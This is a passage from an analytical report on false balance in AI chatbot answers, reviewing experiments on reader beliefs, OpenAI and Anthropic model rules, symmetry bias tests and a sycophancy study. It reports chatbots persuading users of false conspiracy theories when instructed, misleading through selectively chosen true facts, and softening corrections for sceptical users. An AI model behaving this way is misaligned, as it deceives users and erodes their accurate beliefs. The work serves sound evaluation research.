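Readers may also ignore the stated confidence. If a system says "probably", a parent in a hurry may remember only the "yes" or the "no". If readers treat every verdict as certain, their average Brier score is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of verdicts that are correct. Lower scores are better, so this beats the 0.25 they would get from 50/50 only when *r* is above 0.75. Even a calibrated statement that a claim is 65 percent likely would therefore leave such readers worse off than even odds would.

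Experiments would have to show how often readers drop the hedge from a calibrated verdict. If they do it regularly, the third view can no longer claim that calibrated verdicts are never worse than neutral answers, and the developer must again choose between a flat answer and silence, with a threshold that depends on the harm each would do. The verdict on the MMR vaccine is still defensible, because a reader who turns "no, as far as very large studies can tell" into a plain "no" loses very little. On the minimum wage, a reader who turns "job losses are probably modest" into "there are no job losses" ends up with a claim that even the median estimate contradicts. A short account of what each group of economists found would serve that reader better than a carefully hedged verdict.

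## What balanced and one-sided answers do to readers' beliefs

Whether verdicts or neutral answers leave more people mistaken depends on how readers react to them, and the figures used so far for those reactions were invented. Psychologists and communication researchers have measured some of the reactions, mostly using news articles and mock broadcasts, and more recently chatbots.

The experiments measure whether people believe a claim, how much they think experts agree on it, and whether they trust the source. These can change separately. After reading a balanced article, a parent might still believe that the MMR vaccine is safe, but now think that doctors are divided over it and trust the newspaper more because it seemed fair.

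### Balance makes experts seem divided

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four texts. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only the claims against, one only the claims for, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

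A second experiment by the same pair, with 320 undergraduates, had a similar result, according to a press account quoted in Respectful Insolence's *Calling out false “balance” on vaccines and autism* (2013). Students who read a balanced article were far more likely to believe in a link than students who read that there was none. That comparison alone does not show that balance misleads anyone, because the gap could also appear if the one-sided article corrected a belief that the balanced one left unchanged. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need a group that reads nothing on the subject, like the one given the unrelated text. Such a group is also the nearest equivalent to people whose chatbot refuses to answer.

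A balanced article may mislead people simply because it does not tell them what most experts think. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people are still misled when they have that information. Everyone in his experiments saw a table showing how many experts held each view. Some also saw a comment from one expert on each side, with a label explaining how he had chosen the comments. The table already gave the full count, so the comments should not have changed anyone's estimate of expert opinion.

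The first three experiments used film reviews. People estimated the overall critics' score, out of 100, for five films that nearly all critics liked and five that divided them. Those who also read the most positive and most negative comments distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. With an effect of 0.3, the average person in one group scores below about 62 percent of people in the other.) The change in points was small. The average gap between the two groups of films shrank from 35.4 to 34.3 in the first experiment, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third, where people had to rate each comment first. Koehler suspects that the effect is larger in ordinary news, where quotations attract more attention than background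 figures.

After the third experiment, he also asked participants how much the reviewers had agreed in general. Those who had read opposing comments reported much less agreement, by about one standard deviation. This difference may exaggerate the damage, because the question was about "the reviews", and people who had just rated ten pairs of clashing reviews could reasonably have thought it meant those pairs.

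Koehler's last experiment is closer to a public controversy. He showed each of 393 people one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had assessed. The economists largely agreed on two of them. 93 percent accepted a statement in favour of a carbon tax, and 86 percent accepted one in favour of letting taxis charge more at busy times. They were divided on the other two. On one of these, whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 percent said yes, 36 percent said no and 27 percent were uncertain.

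Opposing comments made people perceive less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but made little difference on the two divisive statements. They also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the first two issues to guide government policy. The effect was again modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in perceived agreement. It appeared where critics of neutrality would expect it, because presenting one economist on each side fairly represents opinion on the minimum wage but gives the 2 percent who disagreed on the carbon tax as much space as the 93 percent who agreed.

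Koehler suggests several reasons why people might give weight to a comment even when they know how the researcher chose it. People often overlook how someone selected the evidence, as when they watch an interview with a prison guard picked for his cruelty and think worse of guards in general. Two opposing comments may also make them picture two camps of similar size, or the disagreement itself may leave them feeling that nothing about the subject is certain. A chatbot's summary that presents two sides equally could have any of these effects.

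### When a weight-of-evidence statement repairs the damage

Koehler's table did not fully protect people from the opposing comments, and in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* he calls weight-of-evidence reporting "an imperfect remedy". Three experiments on climate change had more encouraging results. In *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021), Imundo and Rapp found that reading a contrarian view reduced perceived expert consensus, even when a mainstream view accompanied it and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But people who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such drop, and in some cases their beliefs moved closer to the science than before. Imundo and Rapp recommend that journalists include such statements, partly because dissenters can still be heard, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers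 of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different additions. Imundo and Rapp compared contrarian views with and without a weight-of-evidence statement, and found that adding the statement to a balanced answer helps. Koehler compared exact figures with and without opposing comments, and found that the comments do some harm even alongside exact figures. A developer who has already decided to present both sides should include the statement. One who is still deciding whether a settled question needs two sides should also consider Koehler's result.

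The form of the statement seems to matter more than where it appears. In Koehler's experiment with economists, people perceived the same amount of agreement whether they saw the table before or after the comments. He also describes earlier work by Dixon and colleagues in which figures better protected readers' own beliefs about vaccines and autism when shown beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

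Some ways of showing the weight of evidence may not work. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments with 887 people, mostly German students. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate about the vaccine. Some versions had three advocates for the science and three deniers, while others had five advocates and one denier. In the second and third experiments, some viewers first read a short explanation of false balance.

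The debate made people less favourable to the vaccine in all three experiments. Outnumbering the denier five to one did not reliably help, even when every guest spoke. Viewers had noticed the numbers, since about four in five of those asked could recall them exactly. They may have thought the line-up reflected whom the producers had invited rather than what scientists think.

The warning explaining false balance helped a little. In the second experiment it accounted for 2 to 4 percent of the variation in how much people's attitudes, confidence and intentions changed. In the third it had a similar effect on confidence and intentions but no significant effect on attitudes. An advocate's reply to the denier's arguments worked better, accounting for at least twice as much of the variation as the warning on every measure in both experiments. If these results carry over to chatbots, readers will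 not learn which side the evidence supports just from a summary that gives five paragraphs to one side and one to the other. The chatbot would do better to state this directly and explain what is wrong with the weaker argument.

### From expert opinion to the reader's own belief

A fall in perceived expert agreement matters most if it changes what people believe, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a 2015 experiment in which 163 people read messages about medical scientists' agreement on vaccine safety and 43 did not. The messages raised the average estimate of scientific agreement from about 84 to 90 percent. Belief in a link between autism and vaccines fell from 3.07 to 2.15 on the study's scale, about half a standard deviation. The comparison group was small, so the exact size of the change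 is uncertain.

Belief can also fall when perceived agreement falls. PsyPost describes an experiment with 755 people in which misinformation reduced both perceived consensus on climate change and belief that humans cause it. In a smaller, earlier experiment, misinformation also lowered perceived consensus, but its effects on people's own beliefs were inconsistent. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about Koehler's results, because some of the people who underestimated agreement among economists would probably have given the same answer about carbon taxes anyway.

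The CDC's new web page let researchers test two official answers to a question much like one a parent might ask a chatbot. Böhm, Schneider and colleagues surveyed 2,989 American adults for *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, one group read the old statement that there is no link between vaccines and autism, another read the new statement that studies have not ruled out a link, and a third read neither. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that people who read the new statement thought side effects more likely, were less sure that vaccines are safe and were less willing to be vaccinated than those who read the old one. The pattern did not depend on participants' politics.

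Critics of neutrality can cite this result, because "not ruled out" gives no verdict and still changed what people thought. But the test is not clean. The new statement also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, which a neutral chatbot would not do. A refusal would have been closer to what the third group saw. The experiment is better evidence against neutral answers that treat the lack of absolute proof as an open question.

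Such wording could influence many people. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that by April 2025, 63 percent of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proved to cause autism. KFF describes most people as uncertain about the claim rather than firmly convinced of it. A plain answer may be enough for an uncertain parent, but a convinced believer probably needs an argument.

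### What a chatbot's arguments can do

Chatbots can supply arguments at length and fit them to the person. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against their particular version of the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average. When people brought up a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, the model supported them and gave them more evidence, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*. These conversations are therefore a fair example of verdicts that follow the evidence.

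Short dialogues with AI chatbots reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories, but the average participant still leaned towards believing. SuchScience's *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people’s belief in conspiracy theories* gives the drop as 16.5 points (21.4 percent) in the first experiment and 12.4 points (19.4 percent) in the second. Those figures imply that average belief fell from about 77 to 61 out of 100 in the first and from about 64 to 52 in the second. More than a quarter of participants became uncertain of the theory.

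Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a chatbot to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first study, participants' belief in their theory initially averaged 55 out of 100. The table shows how many points belief moved with different models and instructions.

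| Model and instructions | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three leading models in the study mostly complied.

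These results support the defenders of neutrality on an important point, because a wrong answer from a chatbot can change what people believe about as much as a right one. But they don't show that people accept false verdicts more readily than true ones. In the invented figures that made a strong case for neutrality, everyone accepts a wrong verdict but only a quarter of mistaken readers accept a right one. The chatbots' effects were much more even. True arguments moved both convinced believers and unsure people by about a fifth, and false arguments moved unsure people roughly as far in the other direction. The second set of experiments left out people who firmly and correctly rejected a theory, so it cannot show how easily a chatbot would mislead them.

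The models also misled people without saying anything false. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues say it selected suggestive facts and left out context, much as the tobacco companies did in their pamphlets. A developer who checks a neutral summary sentence by sentence could miss the same fault.

People seemed more cautious about repeating what the chatbots told them. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would have posted in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model was used. A wrong verdict may therefore spread mainly because the system repeats it to many users, and less because those users pass it on.

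A chatbot can also weaken a false belief without arguing for a conclusion. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that people held conspiracy theories less firmly after a chatbot prompted them to think about the uncertainties in their own belief. This gives defenders of neutrality an alternative to refusing to answer or giving both sides equal space. But the method is not fully neutral, because the developer has to decide whose beliefs to question. A parent who correctly trusts the MMR vaccine might also become less sure after reflecting on what could be wrong with that belief.

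### Why trust can rise while accuracy falls

Even if verdicts correct more people than balanced answers do, balance could still be worthwhile if it kept the trust of readers who would otherwise leave. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) studied such readers in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*. They built a scripted chatbot, Infobot, that offered eight articles on climate change, four with mainstream views and four with alternative ones, and summarised whichever the user picked.

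People who believe in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than other people did, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. In the first study, 84 Americans with strong conspiracy beliefs gave it 5.48 on a seven-point trust scale, and 93 with weak ones gave it 4.39. In the second, 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate change gave it 5.54, and 35 who did not gave it 4.54. These differences are large, at about 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations.

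The two studies do not show that balance caused the trust. Nobody in either study used a one-sided chatbot, so the believers may have liked chatbots more, or liked being asked. Dubey and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. In the first study, believers spent less time than others on three of the four mainstream articles, reading one of them for an average of 13 seconds when others took 30. They also hurried through one of the alternative articles. Dubey and colleagues conclude that balanced chatbots could reduce polarisation, but people can like a source and still skip half of what it offers.

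Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers valued Infobot because they think the mainstream media leave out views like theirs. If so, the chatbot gained their trust by giving a weak position equal space, which also leads other readers to think experts are divided. Equal space could then raise believers' trust while making other readers' beliefs less accurate.

A chatbot can mislead people and also increase their trust in AI. In the first of the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the chatbot had misled, slightly more than the 0.37-point rise among people with whom it had correctly argued. Participants also found the misleading chatbot more collaborative and its arguments stronger and more informative, but they rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

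Costello and colleagues offer an explanation that applies well beyond conspiracy theories. People cannot check a chatbot's facts during a conversation, so they judge it by what they can perceive, such as its tone, how much new information it gives them, and whether it takes their ideas seriously. An answer can therefore become less accurate while improving on every quality readers notice. The misleading chatbot affirmed a theory that participants already found half credible, while the truthful one told them they were wrong.

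The surveys in which Americans preferred AI answers they saw as unslanted also don't measure whether neutral wording left anyone better informed. Trust is valuable only if the source deserves it, and across the four conspiracy studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

Accuracy and trust do not always conflict. *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* compared a CDC page on vaccine safety with two summaries of the research among 863 unvaccinated Americans. People who read the summaries had a stronger sense that scientists agreed and that the vaccines were safe. They also rated the summaries as more trustworthy than the CDC page, though the difference was very small. Showing people the research may persuade doubters without making them feel they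 are being told what to do.

There is also less evidence of a backlash than one would expect from the argument from trust. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 people and found no evidence that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change backfired among conservatives. Some conservatives may still have resented the messages. Participants in an experiment usually read to the end, but chatbot users who resent an answer can switch to a competitor.

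A verdict can correct more mistaken readers than a balanced answer even if it drives some of them away. Let *a* be the share of mistaken readers who leave before taking in the verdict, *c* the share of those who stay whose minds it changes, and *b* the share of mistaken readers whose minds a balanced answer changes. The verdict corrects more people when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *b*. If *c* is 25 percent, a little below the share who became uncertain in the 2024 conversations, and *b* is 5 percent, which is a guess, the verdict corrects more people as long as it drives away fewer than 80 percent of mistaken readers.

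Defenders of neutrality can answer that this comparison covers only one question. A parent who leaves because of an answer about vaccines also misses every later answer, including ones on less contentious subjects that the parent would have accepted. If those later answers matter a great deal, a much smaller loss of readers could outweigh the benefit of giving a verdict. A trust rating taken right after one conversation is a poor guide to that loss, so researchers would have to track for months whether people came back to estimate it.

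### How long the effects last and whether they carry over

The evidence for a lasting effect is better for chatbots that give their conclusion than for balance. Semafor reports that the reduction in belief after the 2024 conversations lasted at least two months. Koehler measured people's judgements while they could still see the comments, and Schmid and colleagues questioned viewers after a single debate. Their results show that balance can mislead people at the time, but not that the effect lasts.

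One small experiment suggests that the format of an answer can affect readers' beliefs more after a delay than at first. *Misinformation lingers in memory* tested several ways of correcting false beliefs about vaccines, with about 30 people in each group. One group read a list of myths set beside facts. After a delay, they believed more strongly in a link between vaccines and autism than the comparison group did, although no such difference had appeared at first. They may have remembered the myth and forgotten that the text rejected it. Any answer that repeats a false claim runs this risk, even if it says the claim is false, but a summary that gives both sides equal weight repeats the claim without rejecting it.

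Whether a chatbot's errors become entrenched depends partly on how easily people can be corrected. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the researchers told all the participants whom the chatbot had misled what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So a belief is not hard to correct merely because it came from a chatbot. But these participants received a correction within minutes, tailored to what they had just read, along with an admission that the first conversation had been misleading. Most users hear nothing when a developer fixes an answer, so the experiment suggests that errors would last more because users never receive corrections than because they resist them.

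Repeated exposure to balanced wording could have a larger effect than a single test suggests. Böhm and colleagues raise this possibility for the CDC's wording, where even a modest fall in vaccination could matter if it persisted across the population. A chatbot that gave both sides equal weight every time a subject came up would expose readers repeatedly in the same way.

The findings from news may not fully apply to conversation. Koehler's opposing comments came from economists, so people had reason to think that experts disagreed. A chatbot's "some people believe" doesn't refer to experts, and readers may discount it. But they may also assume that a system trained on the research would say if one side were wrong, and take the lack of a verdict as evidence that neither is. A conversation also lets the parent ask which side is right. If the system then answers plainly, the first summary does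 little harm, but if it repeats that opinions differ, the parent has a second reason to think the question is open.

The chatbot experiments have the opposite limitation, since they probably overstate how much a short verdict would change readers' beliefs. In the first three of the 2026 studies, the model averaged 12 or 13 checkable claims about the theory per conversation, and earlier research suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts. A two-line "no" to a question about the MMR vaccine would probably change fewer minds.

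None of the chatbot experiments described here compared a balanced answer with a verdict on the same factual question. Infobot had no one-sided version, and both sets of conspiracy experiments used chatbots that argued for a side. Researchers could test this directly by giving parents one of the five sample answers about the MMR vaccine at random and letting them ask follow-up questions. They would then ask the parents, that day and again a few months later, what they believed, what they thought doctors believed and whether they would use the chatbot again.

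## Whether AI systems give falsely balanced answers

The objection depends on AI systems giving balanced answers to settled questions. Most of the rules that developers publish on this subject tell models to follow the evidence on settled facts. But models don't always follow these rules, and the usual tests of political bias would not reveal this failure.

### What the written rules ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually give context without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest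 arguments for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

This instruction is close to the BBC's "due weight", and it rules out the summary that gives both sides equal weight on the MMR vaccine. But a claim's acceptance doesn't always match the strength of its evidence. In 1984 the bacterial theory of ulcers had promising evidence and little acceptance. The claim that vaccines cause autism now has very weak evidence, but a US government agency treats the question as open and much of the public is unsure. The instruction doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If it means acceptance among experts, acceptance and evidence mostly agree about the MMR vaccine. If it means acceptance among the public, a campaign that succeeded in spreading doubt would lead the model to give the campaign's claims more attention.

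OpenAI also says that where there is no "valid opposing perspective", the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". The model may explain that a theory has no factual evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user. That distinction is hard to keep, because describing the Danish study to a doubtful parent both informs and persuades them.

The two examples are little help with difficult cases. One is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the other is whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The right answer to both is a plain yes, and neither resembles a factual question where a government agency or organised groups dispute the evidence.

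OpenAI's rule on refusals rests on a stronger claim than critics of neutrality need. OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In its example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. Refusing to answer breaks the rule, and so does describing the square's cultural importance without mentioning the 1989 massacre. The example is convincing, but the general claim is doubtful. A refusal leaves people with the beliefs they already had, and those may differ from the status quo view, as they do for a parent who distrusts the MMR vaccine.

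A separate rule against lying covers withholding more directly. Under that rule, a model is "lying by omission" when it deliberately leaves out information that would materially change the user's understanding. The relative strength of the evidence on vaccines and autism is such information, so a model that deliberately left it out of a summary would break the rule even if every sentence were true.

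These rules are defaults, and some are easier to override than others. The rule against avoiding topics is a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that any shift in factual stance is visible. But the shift may be visible only to the person who gives the instruction. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model can tell it to argue one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that the business's customers may not know. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages. That promise addresses the kind of interference seen with Grok, but users cannot normally read those messages to check.

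OpenAI has revised the document twice in 2026. On 18 August it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The clarification matters because people often build the disputed claim into their question. If a parent asks how long to delay the MMR vaccine "since it causes autism", a model that answers only the question about timing leaves the false claim uncorrected.

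On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. The comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) shows that "Seek the truth together", which contained the rules on objectivity and refusals in the 2025 document, is no longer a main heading. One of the five new headings is "Be honest and transparent". The change seems to be mostly in arrangement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice. His main new criticism was that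 many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard cases, which is also true of the older example about tall people.

The new version does appeal to fallibility, but not as a reason for neutrality. 日本時事新聞 describes an added rule that the model must treat its own judgement as possibly wrong, even when confident, and so cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop it. The rule concerns control of the system, not its answers on vaccines. Still, OpenAI's reasoning for it resembles the third view, because OpenAI responds to possible error by making correction easier.

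Anthropic takes a similar position in the rules for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. It asks Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to remain factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Claude should give several perspectives on the minimum wage and on the origin of SARS-CoV-2, where empirical consensus is lacking, but public controversy alone is not a reason to do so on the MMR vaccine.

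In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. Under the order, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is much closer to requiring calibration than to requiring equal space for opposing views. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models.

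The two principles could still conflict in practice. The CDC, which revised its page on vaccines and autism, is part of the same government that buys the models. A supplier whose model plainly contradicts the page is following the truth-seeking principle but may worry that an official will see the answer as ideological. An answer that gives both sides equal weight would carry less commercial risk, whatever the order's wording.

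### Where a model could follow the rules and still mislead

None of these rules recommends false balance on a settled fact. False balance is more likely when a question mixes facts with values. OpenAI gives a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. One paragraph explains that higher taxes could pay for public services and that supporters consider them fair. The next explains that higher taxes could discourage investment or cause wealthy people to move abroad. A last sentence mentions the need to balance revenue, economic effects and fairness. This sample answer has almost the same form as the answers that won most often in Stray and colleagues' experiment on balanced approval.

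This is a reasonable answer to the question of what the government *should* do. But how many wealthy people move abroad when taxes rise is a factual question, and saying that they "could" leave is true whether a handful go or half of them do. The reader learns that each side has an argument, but not how large either effect is or how good the evidence is. A similar answer about the minimum wage would mention that a rise could cost jobs and could lift pay, but leave out the studies that measured both effects.

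A developer could avoid this by having the model weigh the factual parts separately, as with the fast-food jobs in California. OpenAI's general rule on proportionate attention already supports this approach, but the sample answer doesn't follow it, and a model may learn more from an example than from a rule.

### Can a test of symmetry find false balance?

Developers mostly test for political bias by looking for unequal treatment. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of prompts making the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The test measures even-handedness, meaning whether the model answers both requests with equal depth, engagement and quality. It also records how often the model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing arguments.

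Comparing the answers a model writes for two opposing parties works well for detecting bias, because no one has to decide which party is right. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a cursory list for the other is biased. A one-sided essay is not falsely balanced when the user asked for one, since the user knows it is one-sided.

Applied to a settled factual question, the same method rewards the wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator scores how much more support an answer gives to one side than to the other, from 0 for equal support to 1 for support on one side only. Call this gap *g*, and call the corresponding gap in the evidence *e*. A symmetry test penalises the distance between *g* and 0. A test for false balance has to penalise the distance between *g* and *e*. With invented values, the penalties look like this:

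| Answer | *e* | *g* | Symmetry penalty | Penalty for departing from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine, equal-sided summary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| MMR vaccine, calibrated verdict | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Origin of SARS-CoV-2, equal-sided summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Origin of SARS-CoV-2, confident verdict | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The tests agree on the origin of the virus but give opposite results on the vaccine, where the falsely balanced summary gets a perfect score for symmetry. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping settled questions out of a symmetry test. A high score then shows that a model is fair about contested policies, but it doesn't measure how the model answers the parent. A developer who trained a model mainly to improve this score might also teach it to give symmetrical answers to factual questions.

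Symmetry tests are popular partly because they don't require an estimate of *e*. An evaluator looking for false balance must first judge how unequal the evidence is, and by the fallibility argument that judgement may be wrong. Stray points out that checking accuracy isn't enough either, because an answer containing only true facts can still deceive people.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* goes beyond symmetry and sets out five kinds of bias. A model can dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as its own, cover the perspectives unequally, or refuse a political question without a valid reason. Unequal coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". If a user asks whether the MMR vaccine is linked to autism, and the evaluator decides that the evidence leaves no legitimate case for a link, a plain "no" is not biased,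 though refusing to answer without a valid reason would be.

The equal-sided summary, however, passes on all five measures because it neither dismisses nor amplifies the parent's view, offers no opinion, covers both sides and doesn't refuse. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* makes the broader criticism that none of these measures assesses accuracy.

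OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier ones, and that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred did, the second figure would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones. Falsely balanced answers about vaccines would not affect either figure, however often ChatGPT gave them.

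Giving the same verdict whoever is asking is one form of symmetry that does suit factual questions. An evaluator can test for it by putting one question to a system as a liberal, a conservative, a believer and a sceptic and comparing the answers, as Timoneda did with political identities. This method detects answers tailored to what each user wants to hear, but it misses a model that tells every user that opinions differ, so the evaluator also has to examine the content of the answers.

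### What three small models told sceptical users

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models trained to please people soften an accurate answer when the user sounds doubtful, and end up presenting settled science as one view among several. Cheon used three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and three subjects on which scientists largely agree: climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

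Some prompts concerned an established fact, which the model should have asserted. Others stated a common myth as the user's own belief, which the model should have corrected. Each came in five wordings, and the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon reports 135,000 responses to single prompts. (The breakdown given with that total, three models by three subjects by 22,500 conditions, comes to 202,500.)

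A judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for false balance, and every model's scores stayed close to zero however sceptical the user was. Scores for agreement with the scientific consensus stayed close to the maximum. These scores are the study's most direct evidence on whether AI systems give falsely balanced answers, because they measure the answers themselves and not only how the answers changed.

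The scale was too coarse to detect small changes, so Cheon also measured how often the responses used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides. On climate change, Llama's rate of assertive phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's rate of assertive phrases rose by 0.054 and its tone softened. Mistral's answers stayed almost the same. To check that Llama's change was more than stylistic, an independent judge compared pairs of its answers to the same item. The judge picked the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

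Llama's response is better than giving in, but it isn't clearly good. A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so a calibrated model should express the same confidence to everyone. It may reasonably explain more to a sceptic, but a count of assertive phrases can't distinguish explanation from insistence. The overconfident verdict on the MMR vaccine, which includes the phrase "proved beyond all doubt", would probably score better on that count than the calibrated one.

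Cheon also investigated why the models reacted differently, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read information from a model's internal activity. The probe was always right about whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical for Llama and Qwen, but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely failed to register the scepticism, so its steadiness was accidental. The evidence that these internal states cause the models' behaviour is weaker. When Cheon inserted Llama's internal state from a neutral conversation into a sceptical one, the neutral behaviour returned in half the cases, but the result was not statistically significant.

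Knowing why a model answered accurately helps predict how it will answer in other conversations, even if it matters little to the reader who got the answer. The models were less consistent when Cheon put them through five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, ending in openly conspiratorial claims. Mistral became more assertive, while Qwen weakened the most overall. Llama's average score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 points and its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50.

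A sceptic in a long argument with Llama would therefore get firmer denials but weaker statements of what scientists have found. That is a poor way to argue, since a denial without the facts gives the user little to check. But it isn't false balance, because the model didn't start treating the myths as credible.

The result on vaccines is more worrying for the parent in the running example. With a strongly sceptical user, Llama used assertive phrases more often against climate myths (up 0.133) but less often against vaccine myths (down 0.050). Cheon regards this as the most consequential finding, because the people most likely to refuse a vaccine would get the weaker correction. But the change was small. Cheon also combined the three kinds of phrase into one measure, which rises with hedging and two-sided language and falls with assertion. For Llama on vaccines, the published estimates imply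 a rise of only about 0.005 for each step of scepticism, close to zero. When the user was sceptical, Qwen stated vaccine facts more assertively, and the increase was about as large as for its statements on climate. The finding is a reason to worry about one model's corrections, but it is weak evidence that models in general give vaccine myths equal standing.

The models are also much smaller and older than those behind popular chatbots. Larger models usually know more about the research, but they may also be better at noticing what a user wants to hear, so Cheon's results could understate or overstate how well they would do. The main results also come only from subjects with a strong consensus. A model that gave a confident verdict on every question would do very well on these subjects, but it would be badly wrong to give a confident verdict on the origin of SARS-CoV-2. A full test would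 include open questions and penalise verdicts that go beyond the evidence.

### What popular chatbots have done

Commercial chatbots have given falsely balanced answers on some subjects. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), researchers at Queensland University of Technology posed as a casually curious user and asked several popular chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. On the assassination of President Kennedy, all the chatbots presented conspiracy claims alongside well-supported information. The chatbots were much firmer about theories with racist or antisemitic content.

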